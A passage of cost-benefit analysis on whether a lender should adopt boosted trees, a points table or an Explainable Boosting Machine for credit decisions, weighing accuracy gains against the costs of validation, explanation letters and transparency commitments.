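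Whether the trees are worth using depends heavily on how much more accurate they are than the table. Leaving accuracy aside, they cost 64,000 dollars a year more. An extra default and the good customer lost with it together cost 5,500 dollars, so the trees must avoid at least 12 of these pairs a year to pay for themselves. From its test, the lender estimated that they would avoid 24, with a range of about 5 to 43. There is roughly one chance in ten that the true number is below 12 and the lender would be better off with the table.

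Several other findings would change the choice:

- If the lender retrained four times a year and repeated the first validation and the letter tests each time, the trees would cost 175,000 dollars and the table 156,000. The table would win, assuming the accuracy gap stayed the same.
- If the lender received fewer than about 4,850 applications a year, the accuracy gap would be worth less than the extra cost of explaining the trees. This assumes that the cost of validation and auditing doesn't fall with the number of applications, which is roughly true of work done once per model.
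- If an Explainable Boosting Machine led to only eight more defaults and eight more lost customers than the trees, the gap would cost 44,000 dollars. With explanations as cheap to check as the table's, the total would be 50,000, which beats both of the other models.

Such models often score close to boosted trees in the benchmarks, so the lender should test an Explainable Boosting Machine before settling for the trees.

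The answer would also be different if the lender had told applicants that anyone could see how its model works. Accurate letters wouldn't be enough then, whatever the trees saved. The lender would have to use the table or another interpretable model, or openly withdraw the promise.

The potential savings create pressure to release a model even if its letters are wrong. The trees avoid about 11,000 dollars a month in losses, so delaying them for three months to fix the letters would cost the lender about 33,000 dollars. The lender should decide beforehand who can block the release, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on the default rate. The lender should also keep the points table ready, so that if the analyst finds too many wrong letters, it can keep making loans with the table while the engineers look for the fault.
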